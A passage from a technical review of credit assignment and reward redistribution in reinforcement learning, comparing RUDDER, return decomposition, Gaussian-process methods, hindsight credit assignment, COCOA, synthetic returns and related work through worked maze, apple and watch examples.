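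Learning speed doesn't measure spurious reward. The shaping methods took their potentials from RUDDER's own reward redistribution, so they used the same kind of information and still needed far more episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the difference to the original delayed reward, which shaping leaves in place. Spurious rewards on the last 18 moves would also do little visible harm, because preferring one action over another there can't lower the return. The experiment's other measure, the gap in action value between the right and wrong actions at the second move, doesn't cover the later moves either.

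At a delay of 6, the agent learning from redistributed rewards needed 727 episodes with Q(λ), which takes later rewards into account, and 996 when it averaged the immediate rewards. This is what one would expect if some prediction errors cancel when the agent adds up its rewards, but the two learning rules also differ in other ways.

In the second grid world, the agent has to defuse a time bomb and then run away. The grid is 31 by 31, and visiting the bomb earns 1,000 points at the end of the episode with a probability of one half. Each move towards the bomb loses a few points and each move away earns a few, so running away immediately earns more at first but less on average. RUDDER was again significantly faster than the other methods at every delay.

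Here the later moves do affect the return, and the predictor has to be precise to credit them correctly. At step 25, moving away from a bomb at a distance of five squares earns 12.5 points, or 1.25% of the final reward. If the prediction error changes by that much from one step to the next, the change is as large as the reward for the move.

### Fitting rewards that add up to the return

Unlike RUDDER, least-squares return decomposition learns the per-step rewards directly. A network assigns a reward r̂(s, a) to each state and action, and training minimizes the loss

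L = average of [G − Σ r̂(s, a)]².

The return fixes only the sum of the rewards in an episode, so different rewards can fit equally well. Suppose the agent waits in the corridor exactly once in every recorded maze episode in which it opens the door, and never waits in the other episodes. A fit that gives 0 points for the wait and 30 for the door has the same loss as one that gives 15 points for each, so the data can't show that the second is wrong.

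The second fit can also be exploited in a way that RUDDER's differences can't. An agent that waits ten times collects 15 points per wait, or 150 in total. Under RUDDER, it would earn those points repeatedly only if the prediction kept rising, and the compensation reward would cancel them at the end. A least-squares fit has no compensation reward, so the totals are only as accurate as the fit, and the guarantee of Theorem 1 depends on those totals. The fit should correct itself once the new episodes with many waits enter the training data.

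#### Sampling a few steps at a time

Summing the predicted rewards for every step takes a lot of computation when an episode has a thousand steps. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues therefore pick K of the episode's T steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply the sum by T/K to estimate the total. Training minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the return.

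The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and this variation adds a penalty to the loss:

T² × (variance of r̂ within the episode) × (1/K) × [1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)].

The penalty disappears when K = T and is largest when K = 1. It favours rewards that vary little within an episode. Ren and colleagues see this as an advantage, because there are far fewer returns than steps to learn from and the penalty rules out erratic solutions.

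But it also penalizes rewards that are correctly concentrated on one step. For example, a four-step episode might have a return of 100, all due to the second step. The correct rewards (0, 100, 0, 0) and an even split (25, 25, 25, 25) both add up to 100. For K = 2, a random pair of steps includes the second step half the time, so the correct rewards give an estimate of 200 half the time and 0 the other half. Each estimate is off by 100, so the loss is 10,000. The even split always gives 100, so its loss is zero. For K = 1, the correct rewards have a loss of 30,000.

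With K = 1, the method becomes *uniform redistribution*, which spreads each return evenly over the episode. If all episodes have the same length, the learned reward for an action in a state is the average of G/T over all the episodes that contain it. Idle steps therefore get the same reward as important ones if they occur in the same episodes. For example, if the agent always waits in the corridor after taking the key, and never otherwise, waiting gets the same reward as taking the key.

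Uniform redistribution can rank the actions in a state by the returns that usually follow them, but it doesn't preserve total returns. If we treat the switch example as two steps, setting the switch and deciding whether to take the key, each action earns half its average return. Green averages 7 and earns 3.5, while red averages 2 and earns 1. Taking the key earns 4.5 after green and 5 after red. With the key, green totals 8 instead of the true 9, and red totals 6 instead of 10, so even an agent that adds up all its rewards chooses green. Full least squares (K = T) can fit all four returns exactly, so the same agent would choose red.

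#### Results on simulated robots

Ren and colleagues tested their method on locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The simulator normally gives a reward at every step, but the agent received only the sum at the end of each episode. With K = 64, the penalty has about 1.5% of the weight it has at K = 1. Across 30 runs per task, randomized decomposition generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER, uniform redistribution and two other methods. Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns far ahead and to its need for episodes from the current policy. A reward function of state and action can also be trained on older episodes.

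A version that subtracts the penalty from the loss did worse in most tasks, which suggests that favouring smooth rewards helped. Among K values from 1 to 128, larger ones generally did better, but the gain beyond 64 was marginal except in HalfCheetah, whose episodes are the longest on average.

These tasks suit the method because the return is a sum of many per-step rewards, as when a robot earns points for moving forward throughout the episode. In a maze where one action decides the outcome, the same preference for smooth rewards would assign credit to idle steps. The scores also don't measure how well the learned rewards match the true ones, although the two could be compared directly, since the simulator provides per-step rewards.

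### Adding uncertainty to the fit

A least-squares fit gives one number per step and no indication of how reliable it is. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, replace that number with a probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, and choose the distributions that make the observed returns most likely. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, also treat the rewards of different steps as correlated.

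Their model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A neural network gives the mean reward for each state and action, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two steps are correlated. In the standard version, the correlation is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two steps' states and actions, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades as d grows.

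The model needs a training target for each step, but only the return is known. Xiao and Yu use the return minus the estimated rewards of all the other steps. If the return is 100 and the estimates for four steps add up to 80, every step's target is 20 points above its current estimate. The targets therefore don't show which step's estimate is too low, and the kernel determines how the correction is divided among the steps.

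This can help with idle steps. Suppose an episode has ten nearly identical waits, whose rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and one key step whose reward is unrelated to theirs. If each step has its own adjustable estimate, plain least squares corrects all eleven equally, so a fit that starts from zero gives the key step 9% of the return. With the kernel and no extra noise term, each wait gets only 0.11 times as much correction as the key step, which ends up with 48% of the return. The waits still receive the other 52%, and they would receive more if they looked less alike, for example because the background changed.

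According to Xiao and Yu, the model's uncertainty also discourages overconfident rewards in poorly explored situations. But it can't reveal every spurious reward, because the model learns from errors in the total. If the model assigns 15 points each to the wait and the door, the total is exactly right, so no error makes the model less certain. The agent also receives only the mean estimate, so its reward for a step doesn't depend on how certain the estimate is.

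Xiao and Yu tested the method on four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. It outperformed uniform redistribution, randomized decomposition with K = 64 and an agent trained on the delayed reward alone. They chose these tasks because not all MuJoCo environments suit a model of correlated rewards. Even among the four, the best kernel and length scale differed. The standard kernel did best in three tasks but worst in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, possibly because its rewards change abruptly. The computation needed for training also grows with the cube of the episode length.

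*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* (2019) used a Gaussian process to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones, although Xiao and Yu later described their own work as, to their knowledge, the first to use one for reward redistribution. The 2019 tests covered a grid world and eight Atari games in which the true immediate rewards were available. In seven of the nine games, agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the true ones, and significantly better than agents trained on the delayed rewards.

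## Later states that record earlier actions

A predictor can correctly predict every return at the end of the episode and still reward the wrong steps, because later states often record what the agent did earlier. In the maze, each state might include a "has key" bit that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent takes the key and then stays at 1. The agent needs this bit to decide whether to head for the door, but a model that learns from finished episodes can use it at any later step. As a result, a return predictor may give no reward for taking the key. Hindsight credit assignment, a method that works backwards from later events, may make the opposite error and give credit to actions that had no effect on the reward.

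### Reading the outcome off a later state

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the first problem *explaining away*. A later state accounts for the return so well that the predictor doesn't need the earlier action that caused the return. Their theory starts from an environment whose only reward comes at the end and depends only on the last state and action. The last state must therefore contain a record of everything earlier that affects the reward, and the predictor can use that record at the end instead of the earlier actions.

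Suppose the predictor ignores the key until the agent opens the door. Its predictions are 20, 20, 20 and 90, so the redistributed rewards are 20, 0, 0 and 70 instead of 20, 40, 0 and 30. The 40 points for the key have moved to the door. This error can't be detected at the end of the episode, because the last prediction, the compensation and the total are the same as before. An agent that judges actions by their immediate reward gets zero whether or not it takes the key, so it has no reason to take it. An agent that adds up its rewards can still learn to take the key, but it must connect the key with a later reward at the door, and redistribution was supposed to remove that delay.

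The bit causes the fault only because a predictor can be correct at the last step without being correct at earlier ones. A predictor that used the bit at every step would raise its estimate to 60 as soon as the bit changed, and the key would get its 40 points.

Least-squares return decomposition has the same weakness. If the last state reveals the return, the network can reach zero loss by assigning the whole return to that state and zero to every other step, which reproduces the original delayed reward. Sampling a few steps at a time discourages this solution because it penalizes rewards that vary a lot within an episode.

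### Using differences between states

RUDDER's remedy is to give the predictor the difference between each state-action pair and the one before it, instead of the pair itself. In the maze, this changes the key bit as follows:

| Step | Event | "Has key" bit | Change in the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent walks towards the key | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The agent takes the key | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The agent waits in the corridor | 1 | 0 |
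| 4 | The agent opens the door | 1 | 0 |

The key now appears only at step 2. To use this information at the end, the LSTM has to store it at step 2. Storing it changes the memory and therefore the prediction, so step 2 receives a reward. The *Blog post to RUDDER* describes the aim as making the final reward unpredictable from the last difference alone, while keeping it predictable from the whole sequence of differences.

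For this to work, Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume that the differences are statistically independent, meaning that no difference contains information about another. The maze violates this assumption. The door opens only for an agent with the key, so the change from a closed door to an open one at step 4 reveals what happened at step 2. A network could therefore still raise its prediction from 20 to 90 at the door instead of at the key. The agent's policy also links the steps. If the agent turns towards the door only when it has the key, its movements also show that it has the key. Taking differences removes the lasting record of an action, but not the later events that the action makes possible or more likely.

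### Making the predictor commit early

The Atari version also trains the predictor to recognize important events early by adding the average error over all steps to the loss, with a tenth of the weight of the last prediction's error. Among predictors that are equally accurate at the end, this favors those that are more accurate at earlier steps.

Suppose that half of all 500-step episodes return 100 and the other half return 0. The outcome depends on whether the agent takes the key at step 100, and the door opens or stays shut at step 400. One predictor predicts 50 until the key step and the correct return afterwards, while another predicts 50 until the door step. Both have a last-step error of zero. But each step with a prediction of 50 has a squared error of 2,500, so the average over all steps is 500 for the first predictor and 2,000 for the second. After weighting, these averages add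 50 and 200 to the loss, so training favours the predictor that uses the key. A predictor that reacts ten steps after the key adds only 5 more to the weighted loss than one that reacts immediately, so part of the reward can easily be assigned a few steps after the event that earned it.

Another loss term trains the network to forecast, at every step, its own return prediction ten steps later. This also encourages it to store an event when it first appears rather than from a later trace. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that when later states encode an event again, these two terms cause the network to store it "as early as possible". Other auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the original rewards over the next 10 and 50 frames, mainly speed up learning.

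Another approach is to correct the rewards afterwards, using the expected future reward κ. In the maze, with the predictor that ignores the key, κ is 0, 40, 40 and 0 after the four steps. Adding the change in κ to each reward adds 40 points at the key and subtracts 40 at the door, which turns 20, 0, 0 and 70 into the ideal 20, 40, 0 and 30. The total stays the same because the corrections sum to zero. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues estimate κ with temporal-difference learning, so information about the reward at the door still has to propagate back to the key.

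### The full frame in the Atari version

In the Atari version, the predictor's input includes the complete current frame as well as the pixel-by-pixel difference between two consecutive frames. It also includes the current action, the approximate game time and visual features from the policy network, which processes four full frames at once. If a game displays the key the player is carrying, the "has key" bit is in the input again at every step, so the predictor no longer has to store it in memory.

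Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that their treatment of Atari rewards has a similar effect to using differences. They sum the rewards from a game and use only the total as the predictor's target. They don't add a running total to the state, so the LSTM has to track it itself. This argument applies to rewards the agent has already earned, but not to a key whose reward is still to come. Many Atari games also show the current score on the screen, so the full frame contains the running total unless preprocessing removes it.

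When the input includes the full frame, protection against explaining away depends mostly on the loss terms for early predictions, which encourage early storage but can't guarantee it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues blame explaining away for RUDDER's failure in the game Double Dunk.

### Credit in hindsight

Later states that record earlier actions cause the opposite problem when a model uses those states to work out which actions led to them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a method, HCA, which keeps the original rewards but gives each reward a separate weight for every earlier action.

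For an action a in state x and a later state y, the weight is

w = h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) − 1.

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy chooses a in x, and h(a | x, y) is the probability that the agent chose a in x, given that it later reached y. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π is also the probability of reaching y from x after action a, divided by the probability of reaching y from x under the policy as a whole. The weight is positive if the action made y more likely, negative if it made y less likely, and zero if it made no difference.

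Suppose the agent takes the key in half of all episodes, but in every episode where it reaches the treasure. Given that it reaches the treasure, taking the key has a weight of 1/0.5 − 1 = +1 and leaving it has a weight of 0/0.5 − 1 = −1. If the agent waits in the corridor in 10% of all episodes and in 10% of those where it reaches the treasure, waiting has a weight of 0.1/0.1 − 1 = 0.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that an action's advantage can be calculated from these weights. The advantage is the action's immediate reward minus the policy's average immediate reward, plus the expected sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by its weight. With this method, credit no longer depends on how close an action is to the reward, and each episode also provides information about actions the agent could have taken but didn't.

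### When every action looks necessary

The waiting example assumes that the later state does not record whether the agent waited. If it does, for example because the treasure chamber might contain a clock, h no longer measures whether waiting helped. h is then 1 in episodes where the agent waited, which gives a weight of 1/0.1 − 1 = +9, and 0 in the others, which gives a weight of −1. The weights still average zero, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, but in any single episode the agent seems to have needed exactly the actions it took. Rarer actions get larger positive weights.

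Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, call these false weights spurious contributions. They proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, HCA gives the same policy update as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. REINFORCE raises the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to all the reward that followed, whether or not the action contributed to it. If the later state reveals the action, HCA's weight is 1/π − 1 for the action taken and −1 for every other action. The −1 in every weight has no effect on the update, because the action probabilities always sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. This leaves 1/π for the action taken, which gives REINFORCE's update.

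An example shows how much noise this adds. The agent first takes or leaves a key, with equal probability. It then collects 100 apples worth 1 point each. If it has the key, it always opens a door to a treasure worth 20 points. The expected return is 120 with the key, 100 without it and 110 on average, so taking the key has an advantage of 10. Every later state records whether the agent has the key. The table compares single-episode estimates of this advantage using weights that depend on the later state, as in HCA, with estimates using weights that depend only on the size of the reward.

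| | Weights based on the state | Weights based on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key | +120 | +20 |
| Agent leaves the key | −100 | 0 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 110 | 10 |

Both estimates are right on average. But in the first column, the key gets credit for every apple in half of the episodes and blame for every apple in the other half. That column's estimate has a standard deviation 11 times as large, so it takes 121 times as many episodes to reach the same precision. Subtracting the average return of 110, a standard baseline, would also remove the noise here because the apples are always worth the same, but it would not remove the noise from apples with random values.

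Unlike explaining away, which systematically shifts reward to later steps, these false weights average out if the model knows the true probabilities. They are still harmful because an agent learns from a limited number of episodes. The problem is also widespread, because an agent needs detailed states to act well, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that almost every action leaves some trace in sufficiently detailed states. Their typical cases are environments with images, continuous states or only partly visible states.

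### Asking about the reward instead of the state

*Counterfactual Contribution Analysis* (COCOA), the method that Meulemans and colleagues propose, replaces the later state y with a description u of the rewarding outcome:

w = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1.

The weight compares the agent's chance of getting this reward after choosing a with its chance under its usual policy. COCOA-reward uses the size of the reward as u. COCOA-feature trains a network to predict rewards and uses the activations of its second-to-last layer, which describe the rewarding object, as u. Like RUDDER's differences, both versions are meant to keep the record of earlier actions out of the model's input. Harutyunyan and colleagues had already suggested conditioning on the reward or on an encoding of the future, but had not developed the idea.

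COCOA's policy updates are right on average if the weights are exact and the description contains enough detail to predict the reward. Further detail adds noise. Suppose the description also includes whether the agent's torch is lit when it finds the treasure. If the agent finds the treasure with a lit torch, the update strengthens actions that lead to the treasure with a lit torch and weakens those that lead to it with an unlit one, although the treasure is worth the same either way. Meulemans and colleagues proved, for the simplified case of a single decision at the start and a single reward at the end, that less detailed descriptions never give the updates a higher variance.

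They tested this more generally in randomly generated decision trees. HCA's variance was as high as REINFORCE's when every path led to a separate state, and fell as more paths shared states. COCOA's variance rose towards HCA's as the outcome descriptions became more detailed.

#### Results with a key and a door

The main test resembles the apple example. The agent can pick up a key in the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and finally opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. Meulemans and colleagues compared COCOA with a simplified form of HCA that did at least as well as the original, and with several other policy-gradient methods:

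- REINFORCE, with and without a baseline
- a method that uses learned action values (the Q-critic)
- TrajCV, which uses hindsight information to reduce variance
- HCA-return, a version of HCA that conditions on the return instead of a later state

The environment is small enough to calculate the true weights, action values and policy gradient, which makes it possible to separate the flaws of each method from errors in its learned models. With the true weights and 100 steps between key and door, COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately and matched the Q-critic with perfect action values, which is the theoretical optimum. HCA and HCA-return barely improved on REINFORCE and did not learn to pick up the key consistently, even though their hindsight probabilities were exact. With learned models, both versions of COCOA needed fewer episodes than all the other methods, and HCA outperformed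 only REINFORCE.

Meulemans and colleagues also measured a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of the estimate. In the apple example, this ratio is 1 for weights based on the reward and about 0.008 for weights based on the state. In the experiment, the ratio fell for HCA and the other methods as the distance between key and door grew, but stayed stable for COCOA. HCA's problem was variance, while COCOA had low bias and variance. COCOA's ratio stayed higher than the other methods' even when the researchers deliberately used considerably biased weights.

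HCA-return was biased even with exact probabilities. The apple example shows how this can happen. The method multiplies the return by 1 − π/h, where π is the policy's probability of the action (0.5 here) and h is the probability of the action given the return. The return is 120 only if the agent took the key, so h = 1 and taking the key gets 0.5 × 120 = 60. The return is 100 only if the agent left the key, so leaving it gets 50. The difference is 10 points instead of the true 20. The proof behind HCA-return requires every action to be possible with every return, which is not true here.

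In a second environment, the agent made a series of unrelated choices and learned only later whether each one was right. Both versions of COCOA again did better than the other methods. COCOA-reward's learned weights linked each choice to the rewards of its own task, whereas HCA's weights also linked choices to the rewards of other tasks.

### What COCOA still has to learn

COCOA's exact weights are available only in small test environments. Elsewhere, a network has to learn them by predicting the agent's action from the state and a later outcome, and the network's errors can bias the policy updates.

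Rewards of equal size make this prediction harder. Suppose nine of the 100 apples are also worth 20 points. The agent collects ten 20-point rewards with the key and nine without it. Given a 20-point reward, the probability that the agent took the key is 10/19, or 52.6%, instead of 100%. If the network predicts 50%, the key gets no credit. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as some of the apples, COCOA-reward did noticeably worse. COCOA-feature remained reliable because it could distinguish the objects.

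The opposite problem arises with continuous rewards. If every state has a slightly different reward, the exact size of the reward reveals the state, and the false weights return. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as noisy, so that similar values count as the same outcome. COCOA-feature can have the same problem if its learned description includes details that don't affect the reward.

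The correct weights also change with the policy, so the network can learn only from episodes of the current policy. COCOA-reward can learn only from steps with a reward, which may be rare. In his master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), Mátyás Schubert tested the original state-based HCA in three small environments and found that the hindsight model struggled to keep up with the changing policy. Training it on additional episodes from a different policy could worsen the problem, while giving it the current policy's action probabilities helped. COCOA's network also receives information about the current policy as an input.

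With perfect hindsight probabilities, HCA clearly outperformed the standard method in all of Schubert's environments, although it had barely beaten REINFORCE in the key-and-door task. The difference may be due to how much later states reveal about earlier actions. In the key-and-door task, the key bit permanently records the agent's first choice, whereas in Schubert's simplified version of Pong, several actions can lead to the same later state. When Schubert added irrelevant variables to the states, a version of HCA that ignored them always did better than the original. That version only works if the relevant variables are known in advance, while COCOA tries to learn them from the rewards.

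*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) extends hindsight credit to language models. It puts the outcome in the model's prompt and uses the model to estimate how likely each earlier action was, which avoids training a separate network. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cautions that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell luck from causal contribution.

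*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) makes a similar criticism of COCOA, showing that RUDDER, HCA and COCOA all misplace some credit in a small task that mixes skill and luck. In part of this task, the last action has no effect on the random reward that follows it, but among the methods tested, only the ordinary advantage and the paper's own counterfactual method give that action zero credit. COCOA may make this error because its formula applies weights only to later rewards and credits each action with its entire immediate reward. The undeserved credit cancels over many episodes, but in any single episode the last action still gets credit for luck.

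## Luck and coincidence in the training episodes

Even a return predictor that is right at every step can reward the agent for luck, as in the example of the randomly open gate. It can also reward coincidence, where a feature accompanies success in the recorded episodes without causing it. More episodes help against luck because chance events average out, but they don't help against a coincidence that also appears in the new episodes.

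### One decision and fifty steps of chance

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) turns the pocket-watch example into a small environment in which the effect of luck is easy to calculate. At step 0, the agent sees which of four brands a watch is and decides whether to repair it. The watch then spends 50 steps in transport. Each of these steps has a 10% chance of a minor delay, which costs 0.1 points, and a 5% chance of a major delay, which costs 7. The agent keeps choosing between two actions, but only its first choice has any effect. The return is the resale price minus all costs if the agent repaired the watch, and zero otherwise.

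On average, the delays cost 50 × 0.10 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.05 × 7 = 18 points. The expected gain from a repair is therefore:

| Brand | Resale price | Repair | Transport | Delays | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 18 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 4.5 | 18 | +3.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 18 | 18 | −1.5 |

The agent should repair only brands 1 and 2, but it can learn little about this from a single episode. The number of major delays has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 1.54. At 7 points each, the delays add a standard deviation of 10.8 to the return, three times the gain from a good repair. An agent that averages its returns needs about 39 repairs of brand 1 before the expected gain is two standard errors above zero. It needs more than 200 repairs of brand 0, whose expected loss is smaller.

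A perfect return predictor would separate the effect of the decision from the effect of luck. Repairing a watch of brand 1 would earn 3.5 points at step 0, whatever happened in transport. Each later step with a major delay would earn −6.65 points, because the delay subtracts 7 points and the prediction already included an expected loss of 0.35 (5% of 7). Each later step without one would earn +0.35. These later rewards average zero, but their absolute values add up to about 33 points per episode, almost ten times the reward for the decision.

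In this environment, the rewards for luck do no lasting harm because the agent's actions during transport don't matter. If the agent also had to steer the delivery van, the agent would receive the −6.65 points for whichever turn it happened to take when the delay began.

The predictor learns from the same noisy returns, but its input includes the delays. Once it has learned that a major delay lowers the return by 7 points, the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the return for brand 1 falls from 10.9 to 1.9. It can then estimate the value of a repair from about a thirtieth as many episodes.

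### Testing what the agent controls

Selvakumar's own method, which he calls bookmarking, gives no credit at all to steps where the agent's action changes nothing. To find these steps, it counts how often each part of the state changes under each of the two actions. If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the two rates of change, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of steps with each action, and p is the overall rate of change, the test statistic is

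z = |ρ₀ − ρ₁| / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)).

This is a standard test for the difference between two proportions. The method then labels each part of the state:

- *clock*, if it changes on more than 90% of steps under both actions
- *static*, if it never changes
- *controlled*, if z is greater than 4
- *noise*, in all other cases.

The method first uses these labels after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. Suppose by then the agent has taken each action 1,000 times and repaired 20 watches. The part of the state that records a repair has changed on 20 of the 1,000 steps with the repair action and on none of the others, so z is 4.5 and the label is "controlled". With only 15 repairs, z would be 3.9 and the label would be "noise" until a later update. The counter for major delays changes on about 5% of steps under both actions, so its z stays close to zero.

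The method bookmarks decisions that can change a controlled part of the state. For each bookmark, it averages the returns that followed each action, separately for each brand, ignoring the delay counters. At all other steps, the agent acts at random. The method therefore doesn't reward luck, but luck still affects the averages because the method uses the full return without correcting for the reward lost to delays.

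#### Results and their limits

Selvakumar ran bookmarking and his own version of RUDDER 20 times each, and stopped a run when 95% of the last 750 first decisions were correct. Bookmarking labelled every part of the state correctly in all 20 runs. It needed 1,532 episodes on average, against 3,327 for RUDDER. One bookmarking run took 7,757 episodes, but the other 19 took between 1,196 and 1,221, all faster than RUDDER's fastest run, which took 1,603.

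Fixed settings account for nearly all of the roughly 1,200 episodes in a typical Bookmarking run. Bookmarking tries each action at least 60 times for each of the four brands, which takes at least 480 episodes, and the stopping rule requires another 750 that are almost free of mistakes. RUDDER's learning time also depended on its settings, because its network began training only after more than 256 episodes and then updated once every 25 episodes. Different settings could change the size of the gap.

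The experiment also doesn't show that spurious rewards slowed RUDDER down. Selvakumar reports learning times but not the rewards RUDDER gave to each step, so the delay could also have occurred because the network trained slowly. RUDDER still reached the 95% target in every run. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the environment is very small, with two actions and a state of five numbers that the agent can see in full.

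#### When the test gives the wrong label

Comparing the rates is fair only if the choice of action is unrelated to anything else that affects them. In the watch task, random actions during transport ensure this. Suppose instead that the agent chooses action 0 on 80% of snowy steps and 20% of other steps. If it snows on half of all steps, and major delays occur on 10% of snowy steps and 2% of other steps, the delay rate is 8.4% under action 0 and 3.6% under action 1. After 1,000 steps with each action, z is about 4.5, so the test labels the delays as controlled, although neither action affects them.

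The test can also miss parts of the state that the agent controls. In a corridor where one action moves the agent left and the other moves it right, the agent's position changes at almost every step under both actions, so the test would label it a clock. A lever that works under one action in half of the states and under the other action in the rest could change equally often overall under both, and the test would then label it noise. Selvakumar's environment avoids these problems because a single action changes a single part of the state, immediately and always in the same way.

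### Rewarding states that go along with success

Coincidences are a risk for any model that learns which earlier states tend to precede a reward. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, propose a method that relies entirely on such associations. A network predicts the reward at the current step as

r(t) ≈ b(s(t)) + g(s(t)) × [c(s(0)) + c(s(1)) + … + c(s(t−1))].

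Here b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c is the contribution of each earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, suppresses the contributions of earlier states at steps where they don't help predict the reward. After training, c(s) estimates the amount of later reward associated with having been in state s. The agent receives this amount, the *synthetic return*, as soon as it enters the state. Its total reward for a step is αc(s) + βr, where α and β are fixed weights.

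Raposo and colleagues' method adds reward instead of moving it as RUDDER does, so an episode's total can change. They acknowledge that the agent can receive the same reward twice, once as a synthetic return and once from the environment. They say this caused no problems in their tasks, where they could discount later rewards heavily.

The method worked well in another version of the key-and-door task, in which the agent spends 60 steps collecting apples before it reaches the door. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but did not learn to take the key consistently. An agent trained with synthetic returns learned both. Its synthetic return rose sharply when it took the key and stayed near zero for the apples and the door.

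But the method has the same weakness as least-squares return decomposition. If several states predict the same reward, the method doesn't determine which one gets the credit, as Raposo and colleagues point out. In another of their tasks, the agent starts in the middle of a row of 17 states, makes ten moves, and later earns 1 point if it visited a trigger state seven places to the right of its starting point. Every episode that reaches the trigger also passes through the six states before it. The method can learn that those six states are worth nothing by themselves only from episodes in which the agent enters them but turns back before the trigger.

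In the experiment, the synthetic return was high at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere, so the training episodes seem to have included enough of these failures. However, an agent that always takes the same successful path stops producing them, and its new episodes can't be used to tell the cause of the reward from a coincidence. A model trained only on those episodes could give a seventh of the credit to each of the seven states and predict the reward just as well.

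#### Skiing

The best-known result for synthetic returns is in the Atari game Skiing, where the player learns only at the end how many gates they missed. Raposo and colleagues report that their agent reached human performance in less than 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the previous record holder, needed 43.5 billion. Without synthetic returns, their agent failed to learn the game.

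The Skiing agent learned from synthetic returns alone, because setting β to zero worked best. It therefore had no game reward to correct a false association. The published result comes from the best four of 40 runs with randomly chosen settings, and results varied widely even between runs with similar settings. This shows that learned associations can be good enough to solve a hard game, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

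### Coincidences that random play never exposes

Random actions make Selvakumar's comparison fair, but they may never lead to the situations in which a coincidence no longer holds. Suppose a lamp in the maze lights up when the agent takes the key. A hidden switch can also turn on the lamp, but reaching it requires one particular sequence of 12 moves, each in one of four directions. A random policy finds the switch in about one in 17 million episodes (4¹²). In a million recorded episodes, there is a 94% chance that the lamp is never on without the key.

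A predictor that relies on the lamp instead of the key would then make no mistakes. Testing it on new episodes from the same random policy would not reveal this, because the lamp and the key go together in those episodes too.

The mistake appears only when a better policy explores more of the maze. If the agent finds the switch, the prediction rises from 20 to 60, so the agent earns 40 points for turning on a lamp. It loses these points later, when the door stays shut, but an agent that judges actions by their immediate reward would keep going to the switch. Retraining the predictor on these episodes would correct the error, as it did in the switch-and-key example.

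### Removing features that don't affect the reward

When there are few training episodes, irrelevant details can correlate with success by chance. Suppose a predictor's input includes 1,000 random background details, each present in half of all episodes. With ten episodes, there is an 86% chance that at least one detail perfectly separates the successes from the failures. With 30 episodes, the chance is about two in a million.

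Removing irrelevant features before assigning reward can reduce this risk. *Latent Reward* (2024) describes a causal method by Zhang and colleagues that extracts only the parts of the state related to the reward. It proposes going further by using a language model's knowledge of the task to turn each step into a few meaningful measures of performance, from which a second model estimates the reward.

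Selecting features from recorded episodes works only if the relevant and irrelevant ones vary separately. If the lamp is on exactly when the agent has the key, a model can keep the lamp, drop the key and still fit every return. Selection also doesn't remove features that reflect luck. In the watch task, the counter for major delays has a large effect on the return, so a filter for reward-related features should keep it. Such a filter checks whether a feature affects the reward, while Selvakumar's test measures whether the agent can affect the feature.

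#### Asking a language model for the causes

Prior knowledge can sometimes separate features that the data can't. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) give a language model the record of an episode and ask which earlier events plausibly contributed to each outcome. The model assigns each event a weight, and a program divides the reward in proportion to the weights. If the model gives the key a weight of 0.6 and the door 0.3, a reward of 90 becomes 60 for the key and 30 for the door. The program can then divide the key's and the door's shares among the events that led to them, without changing the total.

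Corcoll and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, with all rewards delayed until the end. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, their agent scored about twice as high as one using the method from *Latent Reward*. An agent trained with standard PPO did little better than random play.

The method assumes that the environment works as the language model predicts. The model is likely to credit the key over the lamp because keys usually open doors. In a maze where the lamp opened the door and the key was a decoy, the same association would lead the model to credit the key wrongly. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to consider whether the outcome would have been less likely without an event, but the result is still a judgement about the recorded episode, because the method doesn't rerun the episode without that event.

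### Subtracting luck in hindsight

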